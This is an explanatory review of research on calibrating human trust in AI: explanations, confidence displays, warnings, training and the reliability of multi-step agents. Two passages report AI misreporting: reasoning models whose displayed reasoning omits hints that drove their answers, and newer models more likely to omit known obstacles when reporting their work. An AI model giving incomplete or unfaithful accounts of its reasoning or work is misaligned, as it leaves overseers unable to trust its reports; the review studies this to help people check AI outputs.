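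Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had often used an AI far more accurate than its users, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

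People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people or the AI working alone. On beer reviews they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone. When an explanation of the AI's answer was added, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant change. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

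On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out in an average score. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those offsets a loss of about five points on the other eight. The average would then stay the same even though people had become worse at catching the AI's errors.

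For the law-school task, one of the researchers had written a short argument supporting each answer, right or wrong, in the same tone. It is hard to blame participants for accepting a competent argument for a wrong answer.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. Explanations therefore don't always make people accept more errors, but in this case much of the protection against errors seems to have come from people's existing ability to judge the reviews themselves.

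The researchers also tried adding an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they did not get much better at telling which of its answers were wrong, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often follow a wrong AI because checking it takes too much effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives people no new reason to check.

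In a series of studies, people solved mazes with help from an AI that named one of four exits as the true one and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares but not in the easy or medium ones. In later studies, overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money.

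The checking rule gives the same pattern. Suppose a participant would pay 50 cents to avoid a wrong answer, and the AI is wrong one time in five. A check that always catches the error then saves an average of 10 cents. In a large maze, finding the way without help might take effort worth 30 cents, while tracing the path highlighted by the explanation takes effort worth 4, so checking is worthwhile only with the explanation. In a small maze, where solving takes effort worth 3 cents and tracing takes effort worth 2, the participant should check either way, so the explanation changes little.

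The mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers made its path cross a wall, so anyone who traced the path carefully would find the error. Explanations of medical or legal advice rarely contain such clear proof of an error.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that, in decisions about single cases, an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare useful explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical problems, which are very hard to find but quick to check. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If it labels a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may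 call the film terrible at the end.

The lift engineer would gain much more from an explanation of the first kind. Suppose the program directs her to a part she can inspect, and the inspection confirms every right diagnosis and exposes 95 per cent of the wrong ones. She accepts 80 right diagnoses and one wrong one, and diagnoses the other 19 faults herself. If she again gets 60 per cent of those right, about 91 diagnoses are right in total, compared with 80.4 when she could only judge whether the readings looked sensible.

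Even an AI that is usually wrong can help people if they can always tell when it is right. In an example from Fok and Weld, such an AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, yet it raises the accuracy of someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone to 82 per cent, and of someone who is right half the time to 55 per cent.

The claim also affects how explanations should be designed. Suppose an AI system is asked which of three exits is nearest. If it shows a path to only one exit, people can see that they can reach that exit but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation will not help people judge whether to trust the answer, but that showing the shortest path to every exit will.

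Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 comparisons from earlier research. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them, and none of those clearly showed that it had helped people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone. They judged that it did allow verification in the other five, and in all of those people and AI together beat both. This split is remarkably clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. One of the five successes, a quiz experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, who included Weld, had earlier listed it as a case where people and AI together did not beat the AI alone.

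Outperforming both the person and the AI alone is a demanding standard, and an explanation can be useful without meeting it. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words could not prove a review fake, but people who saw them became somewhat better at switching to the AI's advice only when it was right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used automation more accurately and trusted it more when they could see more of how it worked. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a brain-imaging paper, describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues in which trust based on a simulated drone swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections. Explanations probably help most dependably by letting people verify the AI's advice,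 but these results make it unlikely that this is the only way they help.

### Does a language model's reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models display a chain of reasoning before their answer. This reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasoning an AI model displays includes what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, it had evidently used the hint, so a faithful account would have included it. On average, the hint appeared in the displayed reasoning in 25 per cent of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet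 and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply, but the results show why nobody can assume that displayed reasoning is complete.

Understanding how a machine works may not matter to someone checking a single answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help people verify an answer even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached it, just as people often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. If a model displays a proof, a mathematician can check each line without knowing how the model found it. The length of the proof may matter more to her, since she has little reason to read ten pages if checking them takes longer than solving the problem.

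An explanation's faithfulness matters much more to someone who wants to know where the model will fail. Suppose a model gets a question right because of a hint but shows a tidy derivation that never mentions it. A reader may verify the answer correctly, but she will also expect the model to do equally well without the hint, and that may be wrong.

### Understanding one output and understanding a system's limits

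Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own formula to design the apartment that misled their participants. They could see immediately that the formula overvalued extra bathrooms, and they note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model. Transparency helped the researchers work out which prices would be wrong, although it did not help participants correct the price of this apartment.

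They had time to study the formula, and they were looking for a weakness in the system. The participants had a price to estimate. People in different roles need to know different things:

| Role | What the person decides | What it helps to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to act on this output | Whether the output is right, or whether this case is one the system handles badly |
| Manager or commander | Where to use the system, and who supervises it | How often and in what conditions it fails |
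| Developer | What to repair | What in the model or its data caused an error |
| Auditor | Whether the system is acceptable | Whether it uses forbidden grounds, such as race |

An explanation that is useless for one task may be valuable for another. A list of the facts that most influenced a loan decision may not show the loan officer whether the applicant will repay, but an auditor who reads a thousand such lists may discover that the system uses postcodes as a proxy for race.

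Operators also need to know a system's limits, but they may not need to work them out from the model's internals. In the apartment experiments, a plain warning about the odd combination of rooms helped people more than the formula did. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) review research on people working with AI in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*. They argue more broadly that transparency should mean more than explaining an algorithm, and that information about its confidence and performance may do more to keep users vigilant than an explanation would.

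### Do soldiers need explanations?

In military use, people disagree about whether soldiers should have explanations at all or whether tests and training are enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as relevant to the responsible use of military AI. Wood is one of those who think soldiers need practice with a system more than explanations of it.

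Wood's case is partly practical. When a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use. A soldier supervising a weapon may have only seconds to read an explanation. A short one may leave out the factor that matters, while a full one may require an engineer's knowledge to understand. Wood also worries that explainability will become a formality. Commanders may assume that anyone can supervise a system that comes with explanations, and so neglect to train people in its particular faults.

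Wood compares the soldier's position to that of a dog handler. Nobody can read a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with one knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general far better and still be worse at predicting what that dog will do. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. The comparison is persuasive for a system that stays the same, but a developer can replace a program's model overnight, and the soldier's experience is then with a different system.

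Wood's main historical example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing the 290 civilians on board. He attributes the disaster to poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system, and argues that making the system explainable would not have addressed the problem. Yet such overconfidence is partly a failure to understand the system's limits. The case is stronger evidence against relying on explanations of individual outputs than against teaching crews how their systems can fail.

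Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, take a more favourable view of explanations. They work on data science for the Dutch military and want models to be transparent and explainable to their users. Their example is mission planning, where some methods assume that a small change in conditions will produce only a small change in the outcome. In war, conditions can change abruptly. A commander who knows about this assumption can be cautious before a failure exposes it, which may not be possible with test results alone.

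Lindelauf and Meerveld also argue that companies should open their systems to trusted government partners for audit, even if they keep them closed to everyone else. Such audits would help armed forces decide what to buy and where to use it, but that doesn't mean a soldier needs an explanation with each output. Lindelauf and Meerveld don't say what kind of explanation a soldier or commander needs, and they cite no experiment in which explanations improved soldiers' decisions.

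The answer probably depends on the system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should discuss particular systems instead of "AI" in general. The crew of a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has no time to check its choice of target, so they have to rely on testing and on limits set in advance. An analyst using a program that suggests targets from satellite images and intercepted messages may have several minutes, and if the program's explanation directs her to the image, she can examine it herself.

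However, an analyst can catch an error only if the source she checks is correct. A military database had wrongly listed the school for at least a decade. An explanation citing the database would have been accurate, and looking up the entry would have shown her the same wrong information. To catch the mistake, she would have needed a source independent of the database, such as a recent photograph of the building.

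## Which warnings, displays and training improve calibration?

The analyst with a recent photograph of the building can check the system against an independent source. Operators without such a source depend on information from the system and its designers, so researchers have tried many ways of showing them when to trust the system. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on such interventions and compares them on four dimensions.

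Interventions to improve trust calibration differ in four ways. First, they can come before, during or after use. Second, they may or may not make trust more warranted. Information about a system's error rate can do this, but a good reputation or a human-like face may raise trust without making the system more reliable. Third, they can be static, and so the same for everyone, or adapt to a user who is relying on the system too much or too little. Fourth, they can concern the system's performance or the process by which it reaches its outputs. Explanations concern process, while most of the interventions below concern performance.

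Results across the 96 papers were mixed, and none of the experiments took place in the field. Most researchers checked only whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. People can pass that test while overtrusting both systems.

### Live confidence displays

A live display shows how confident a system is in its current output, so that the operator can follow the system when confidence is high and use her own judgement when it is low. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change as they flew.

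Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated its accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work.

A confidence display does not always improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, participants predicted 40 more and chose each time between their own answer and an AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

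People who saw the AI's confidence figures chose the AI more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, even when they had to hand over the case without seeing its answer. Without the figures, people relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. Yet showing the figures did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions.

The reason seems to be that people and the AI found the same cases hard. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was ahead at every level of confidence. The following made-up figures have the same averages and show why this matters:

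| AI's confidence (and accuracy) | Person A's accuracy | Person B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 52% |
| 65% | 65% | 58% |
| 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 85% | 65% | 72% |
| 95% | 65% | 78% |
| *Average: 75%* | *65%* | *65%* |
| *Best result with the display* | *77%* | *75%* |

Person A should overrule the AI when its confidence is 55 per cent, which raises her score by only two points, to 77. She would gain less in normal use, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many low-confidence cases. Person B, like Zhang's participants, should follow the AI in every case, so its confidence gives her no reason to change any decision. The pilots had an advantage over both, since they could see whether their response to the ice was working.

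Displays also take attention. Wischnewski and colleagues report that uncertainty cues increased workload in some experiments but not in others. An operator with little time may prefer an instruction to information about the situation, but a wrong instruction does more harm than wrong information. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* describes another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots flew with a display of the aircraft's status, a display of commands, or neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. Pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no display, and the difference was particularly large with commands.

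*Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* reports preliminary interviews with pilots about tools for choosing where to divert an aircraft. Some pilots wanted the tools to be guaranteed trustworthy and rejected the idea of calibrating their trust during an emergency.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

An AI's confidence figure can be wrong for the same reasons as its answer. Zhang and colleagues checked that their AI's confidence figures matched its real accuracy before showing them to anyone. Many systems would fail this check, especially on input unlike their training data.

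For example, a technician may use a program that identifies insects better than she does from clear photographs but worse from degraded ones. If the program displays its true accuracy on each kind, she follows it only on the clear photographs, and 90.5 per cent of her identifications are right. If it falsely displays 90 per cent for the degraded photographs as well, she follows it on both kinds, and her score falls to 84.5 per cent. A test on clear photographs alone would not reveal the problem.

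Developers can add a separate warning when an input differs from the system's training data. One program for assessing skin lesions gives each image a melanoma score and a reliability score, which measures how closely the image resembles those used to train the program. It gave one image a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. A user who saw only the melanoma score would have no sign that the image was unlike the training images. The reliability score needs testing too, since unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust in one experiment covered by Wischnewski and colleagues' survey.

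In another experiment from the survey, people given a wrong figure for a system's reliability soon disregarded it and went by what they observed. Operators who seldom learn whether an output was right can't correct a wrong figure this way.

### Putting uncertainty into words

Language models usually give their users sentences instead of percentages. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how users respond when those sentences express doubt. They asked 404 people medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers expressed doubt, people agreed with it less, relied less on its wrong answers and gave more accurate answers themselves. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." worked best.

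This result is useful, but it does not show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a system is often wrong, anything that makes people follow it less can raise their scores.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that how often people relied on an answer depended heavily on the exact wording that introduced it. They relied on it 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent after the neutral "I would answer it's" and 92 per cent after "I'm quite sure it's". A developer who treats "pretty sure" and "quite sure" as equivalent could change people's reliance by 40 percentage points without meaning to.

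A model may also have a usable estimate of its own accuracy that its wording does not convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that three models assigned to their answers with readers' estimates of whether those answers were right. Readers saw only the models' explanations. The study measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

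The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but readers scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with different degrees of certainty. To simulate a model that always expresses its confidence accurately, they kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this simulation, readers' trust was better calibrated, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

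However, their answers to multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, people gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, theirs was right 33 per cent of the time and the model's 39 per cent. Knowing when to doubt the model did not help people who had no better answer of their own, though it would have helped someone who could look up the doubtful answers.

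These models are old, but newer evidence suggests the problem remains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions, and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to discard more than half its right answers to cut its error rate to 5 per cent.

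This means that an operator who checks answers instead of discarding them would have to check about 61 of every 100. Of the 75 right answers, she could accept at most about 37 unchecked, along with two wrong ones. Most of the answers she checked would be right.

### Telling people about a system's limits

A developer can state a system's limits once, before anyone uses it, which costs much less than a live display. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who rated 15 outputs of the skin-lesion program.

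One group received only basic information about the program. Other groups also saw examples of confident outputs, unconfident outputs, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the program's scores, even though the lesion was the same.

Showing people confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference to calibration. The clearest difference was between the group told about the program's weakness and the group given basic information. It appeared in ratings of individual outputs but not in a general trust questionnaire. The researchers compared those ratings with six measures of the program's performance, such as accuracy, and the difference between the groups was significant for three.

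Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about a third of the variation in the gap between ratings and the program's performance, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent.

That comparison probably exaggerates what people learned from experience. Suppose everyone rates the program at 70 per cent, whatever they see. People who saw it get 70 per cent of cases right will be perfectly calibrated, and those who saw it get 90 per cent right will rate it 20 points too low. The set of cases then explains all the variation in calibration, although nobody has learned anything. In the study's raw ratings, the set of cases explained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

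Telling people a system's limits seems more useful when they can recognise the conditions in which those limits apply. In an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, included in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, people learned what a self-driving car could and could not do. This knowledge increased their trust in both a more capable and a less capable car, yet they had fewer accidents with the less capable one. Both results could occur if people had learned when to take over, which a single trust rating does not measure.

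### Deciding before seeing the advice

Prompts can also make people think before they accept an output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied such designs, which they call cognitive forcing. In one, people give their own answer before they see the AI's. If the two differ, they have a reason to look again.

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Outside the laboratory, a busy operator who dislikes having to answer before seeing the advice can enter any answer to reach it. If each first answer takes 30 seconds, someone with 200 cases a day would spend 100 minutes on them.

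It is less clear that deciding first helps people judge when to rely on the AI. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely.

### Hearing about failures and seeing them

Trainers can tell operators how a system fails or let them watch it fail. Telling them has had limited effects. In Skitka's study, students made fewer commission errors after learning about automation bias, but no fewer omission errors. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which teaching people how a system worked helped less than adding explanations to its outputs.

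Practice seems to help in some experiments, but people don't always learn much from seeing errors. Zhang's participants saw whether the AI was right after each of 60 cases, but those without the confidence display still relied on the AI about equally in cases it handled well and cases it handled badly. The quiz teams did learn to choose between their AIs, but they could discuss each answer and had some knowledge of their own. Operators probably learn most from an AI's failures when they can see something the failures have in common.

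The order of successes and failures also matters. In one experiment from the survey, people whose system dropped from perfect reliability to 80 per cent judged it less reliable than did people whose system had been at 80 per cent throughout. A demonstration in which everything works may therefore lead operators to overreact to the first error.

A few practice cases may not include any errors. The trainer can add some, but a trainee who sees five failures in 20 cases may conclude that the system fails a quarter of the time. It would make sense to show her the failures so that she learns to recognise them, and to tell her separately how rare they are in actual use. None of these experiments tested that combination.

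### Prompts that respond to the user

Warnings that appear all the time are easy to ignore. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, note that many researchers have studied continuous displays, but few have studied how to detect poor calibration. In their method, the system infers it from what the user does:

| | System's current accuracy is high | System's current accuracy is low |
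|---|---|---|
| User relies on the system | No prompt | Prompt to rely on it less |
| User works alone | Prompt to rely on it more | No prompt |

In a 2020 experiment on detecting potholes, people who received these prompts did better than those who continuously saw information about the system's performance. The prompts appear only when there is a mismatch, so they take less attention than a constant display.

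The method needs an accurate estimate of the system's current performance, so degraded input is a problem here too. It also infers trust from behaviour, but an overloaded operator may rely on a system she distrusts. A prompt to take over would then add to her load.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to measure the mismatch directly. At each step, it calculates

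gap = estimate of the user's trust − estimate of the system's trustworthiness.

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. The first depends mostly on whether the user accepted the last answer and partly on her ratings. The second starts from the model's score on a general knowledge test and changes when an observer records a fault or an improvement. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold of between 0.06 and 0.08, the system shows a warning and may change the instructions it sends to the model.

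Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 recorded steps. When the system detected overtrust and showed only its standard warning to verify the output, the estimate of the user's trust did not change in 21 of 26 cases. When the observer had the model correct its answer, the gap narrowed in all six cases of overtrust.

Those six cases are weak evidence that users' judgement improved. Each correction counted as evidence that the system was trustworthy, so it narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness by raising that estimate. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose too. The corrections improved the answers but did not necessarily make users better at spotting bad ones. When the researchers introduced faults, users' trust did not change in 16 of 25 cases.

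The starting estimate causes another problem, because it led the system to class every participant as undertrusting before the first answer. One participant's questionnaire, for example, gave an initial trust of 0.658, while the model's test score set its trustworthiness at 0.925. The system's message for undertrust tells users that they can rely on it. But a high score on a general test is weak evidence of how well the model will do a particular legal task, so initial caution was reasonable. Ding and colleagues recognise this fault and recommend starting from evidence about the task.

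### Better discrimination or just more or less trust?

A message that is the same for every output can raise or lower trust, but by itself it can't help an operator tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an operator accepts 90 per cent of its outputs, whether right or wrong. A general warning lowers her acceptance rate to 70 per cent for both. She now accepts 14 wrong outputs instead of 18, but she also rejects 16 more of the right ones.

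To improve discrimination, an intervention has to give the operator something that varies with the system's chance of being right, or teach her to recognise it herself:

| Intervention | When it acts | Static or adaptive | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live confidence figure | During use | Static | Improves it if the figure is accurate for this kind of input |
| Wording matched to confidence | During use | Static | Improved it in a simulation |
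| General warning | Before or during use | Usually static | None to be expected |
| Stated limits | Before use | Static | Possible if people can recognise the conditions |
| Deciding before seeing advice | During use | Static | Uncertain; mainly reduces overreliance |
| Practice with failures | Before use | Usually static | Possible if the failures share a visible feature |
| Prompts triggered by behaviour | During use | Adaptive | Can improve it if the estimate of current accuracy is right |

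A confidence figure counts as static here because everyone sees it, even though the figure changes from case to case.

Like general warnings, apologies and promises after an error don't tell operators which output will be wrong next. Wischnewski and colleagues found mixed results on whether they restore trust. In one experiment, they made a system seem more benevolent and honest but did not change how capable people thought it was. If the fault has not been fixed, leaving that judgment unchanged is better for calibration than raising it.

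## What changes when the machine is an agent that acts over many steps?

Most of the operators described so far judge one output at a time, like the clerk with her invoice program. Suppose her company now gives the whole job of paying invoices to an AI agent. The agent searches the company's email for invoices, compares them with delivery records, pays the suppliers and writes to confirm each payment. At the end of the day it sends her a paragraph about what it did.

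An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and some actions, such as payments, are hard to undo. The clerk reads a short summary and sees few of the actions behind it. The agent also gathers its own input, so she may never see which emails and records it used. With the old program, she could notice that an invoice was handwritten and decide on it herself.

### How errors accumulate

If every step is equally reliable, steps fail independently and nobody corrects an error, then

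chance that the whole task goes right = (chance that one step goes right)^(number of steps).

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes a 50-step task without error only about 61 per cent of the time, because 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61. If it gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right, the figure is about 95 per cent.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
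| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99%, but the agent corrects four errors in five | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The clerk can therefore overtrust the agent even if she correctly judges everything she has seen. If she watches 100 steps and 99 go well, she has a fair idea of its reliability per step. But if she expects the same success rate for whole tasks, she will overestimate the agent's chance of completing a 50-step task by 38 percentage points.

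Self-correction makes a large difference, as the middle row shows. Coding agents have many chances to correct themselves, because a program that doesn't run usually produces an error message. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, attributes agents' growing success on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. But a payment to the wrong supplier produces no error message, so an agent may correct most of its errors in one job and hardly any in another.

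Errors also tend to be linked. Suppose the agent opens the wrong delivery records at the start of one task in ten and then gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine tasks. Its average reliability per step is still 99 per cent, but it completes about 90 per cent of its 50-step tasks without error, compared with 61 per cent if errors were independent. The failed tasks contain five wrong steps on average.

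In this example, the clerk could prevent nearly all the failures by checking which records the agent opened. If the errors were independent, she would have no reason to check any one step more closely than the others. Later steps may not expose the original mistake because they use the same wrong records and so agree with each other, much as the hourly positions on the *Royal Majesty*'s chart agreed with the GPS they came from.

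### Reliability by length of task

METR measures an agent's tasks by how long they take a human expert, because the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, these were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). An operator who needs GPT-5 to succeed 80 per cent of the time should therefore give it tasks less than a fifth as long as an operator who accepts a 50 per cent success rate.

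If GPT-5 had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, its 80 per cent horizon would have been about 44 minutes (0.5^(44/137) ≈ 0.8). The real figure is lower because length is only part of what makes a task hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An operator who repeats similar tasks can learn which ones the agent handles well, which gives her a better guide than the average success rate for tasks of that length.

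GPT-5 is now far behind the best models. In November 2026, METR published new measurements using tasks that it estimates would take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand. METR's own post, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

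METR had struggled with measurement all year. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its tasks included relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. In March, it reported that its results had become more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. From May, it warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also gives no 99 per cent horizon, the figure many operators would most like to know, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

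The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. METR times human experts who are new to the project, so someone who knows the code may need much less time. METR's established tasks are also self-contained, mostly concern software, and can be scored by a computer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

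The November update included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is awkward for operators, who find judgement-heavy work the hardest to check.

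Companies' figures for real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Success rates also varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35 per cent at launching it and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

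Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly misleads people about what agents can do at work. The gap is wide, since an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of a working week ought to do better than 35 per cent on a day's work. But OpenAI's figures are its own estimates for its own projects, and METR had said for some time that its tasks were cleaner than real ones. An operator in another line of work shouldn't apply either number to her own tasks. To use the reliance rule, she needs to know how reliable the agent is on tasks like hers, and she may have to find out by giving it some.

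### Summaries and actions that can't be undone

When her agent finishes, the clerk has to decide from its summary whether to look further. Suppose it completes 80 out of 100 tasks correctly and mentions the problem in half of the 20 it gets wrong. Ninety summaries then mention no problem, and 80 of those tasks, or 89 per cent, went well. If it mentions the problem in only a quarter of its failures, the figure falls to 84 per cent. She should then trust clean summaries less, even though the agent does the work just as reliably as before, but she could not detect the change from a clean summary.

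Newer models don't necessarily write more complete reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, though they did about as well on most of OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend.

A complete report may still come too late if the agent has already paid the wrong supplier. Under the checking rule, some steps are worth checking and others are not. Suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong, and a check costs 50 cents and catches nine errors in ten. If a mistake costs $2 to fix, checking an action saves less than 2 cents on average. If a wrong payment loses $500 for good, checking a payment saves an average of $4.50. The clerk should let the agent sort the invoices by itself, but should approve the payments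 before they go out.

Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its Claude models, and classed 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, so the figure is self-reported and approximate.

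Even if the figure of 0.8 per cent for irreversible actions is accurate, a much larger share of tasks can include one. If every action were equally likely to be irreversible, about a third of 50-step tasks would contain at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 0.33). These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would make the share lower overall but much higher for those tasks. Operators also have to notice a reversible action in time to undo it. For example, they can recover a deleted file only until someone clears the backup.

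### How users grant and withdraw autonomy

Anthropic's study also covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, it needs the user's permission to run a command or change a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it works.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
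| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users have learned something like specificity, trusting the agent with most but not all of the work.

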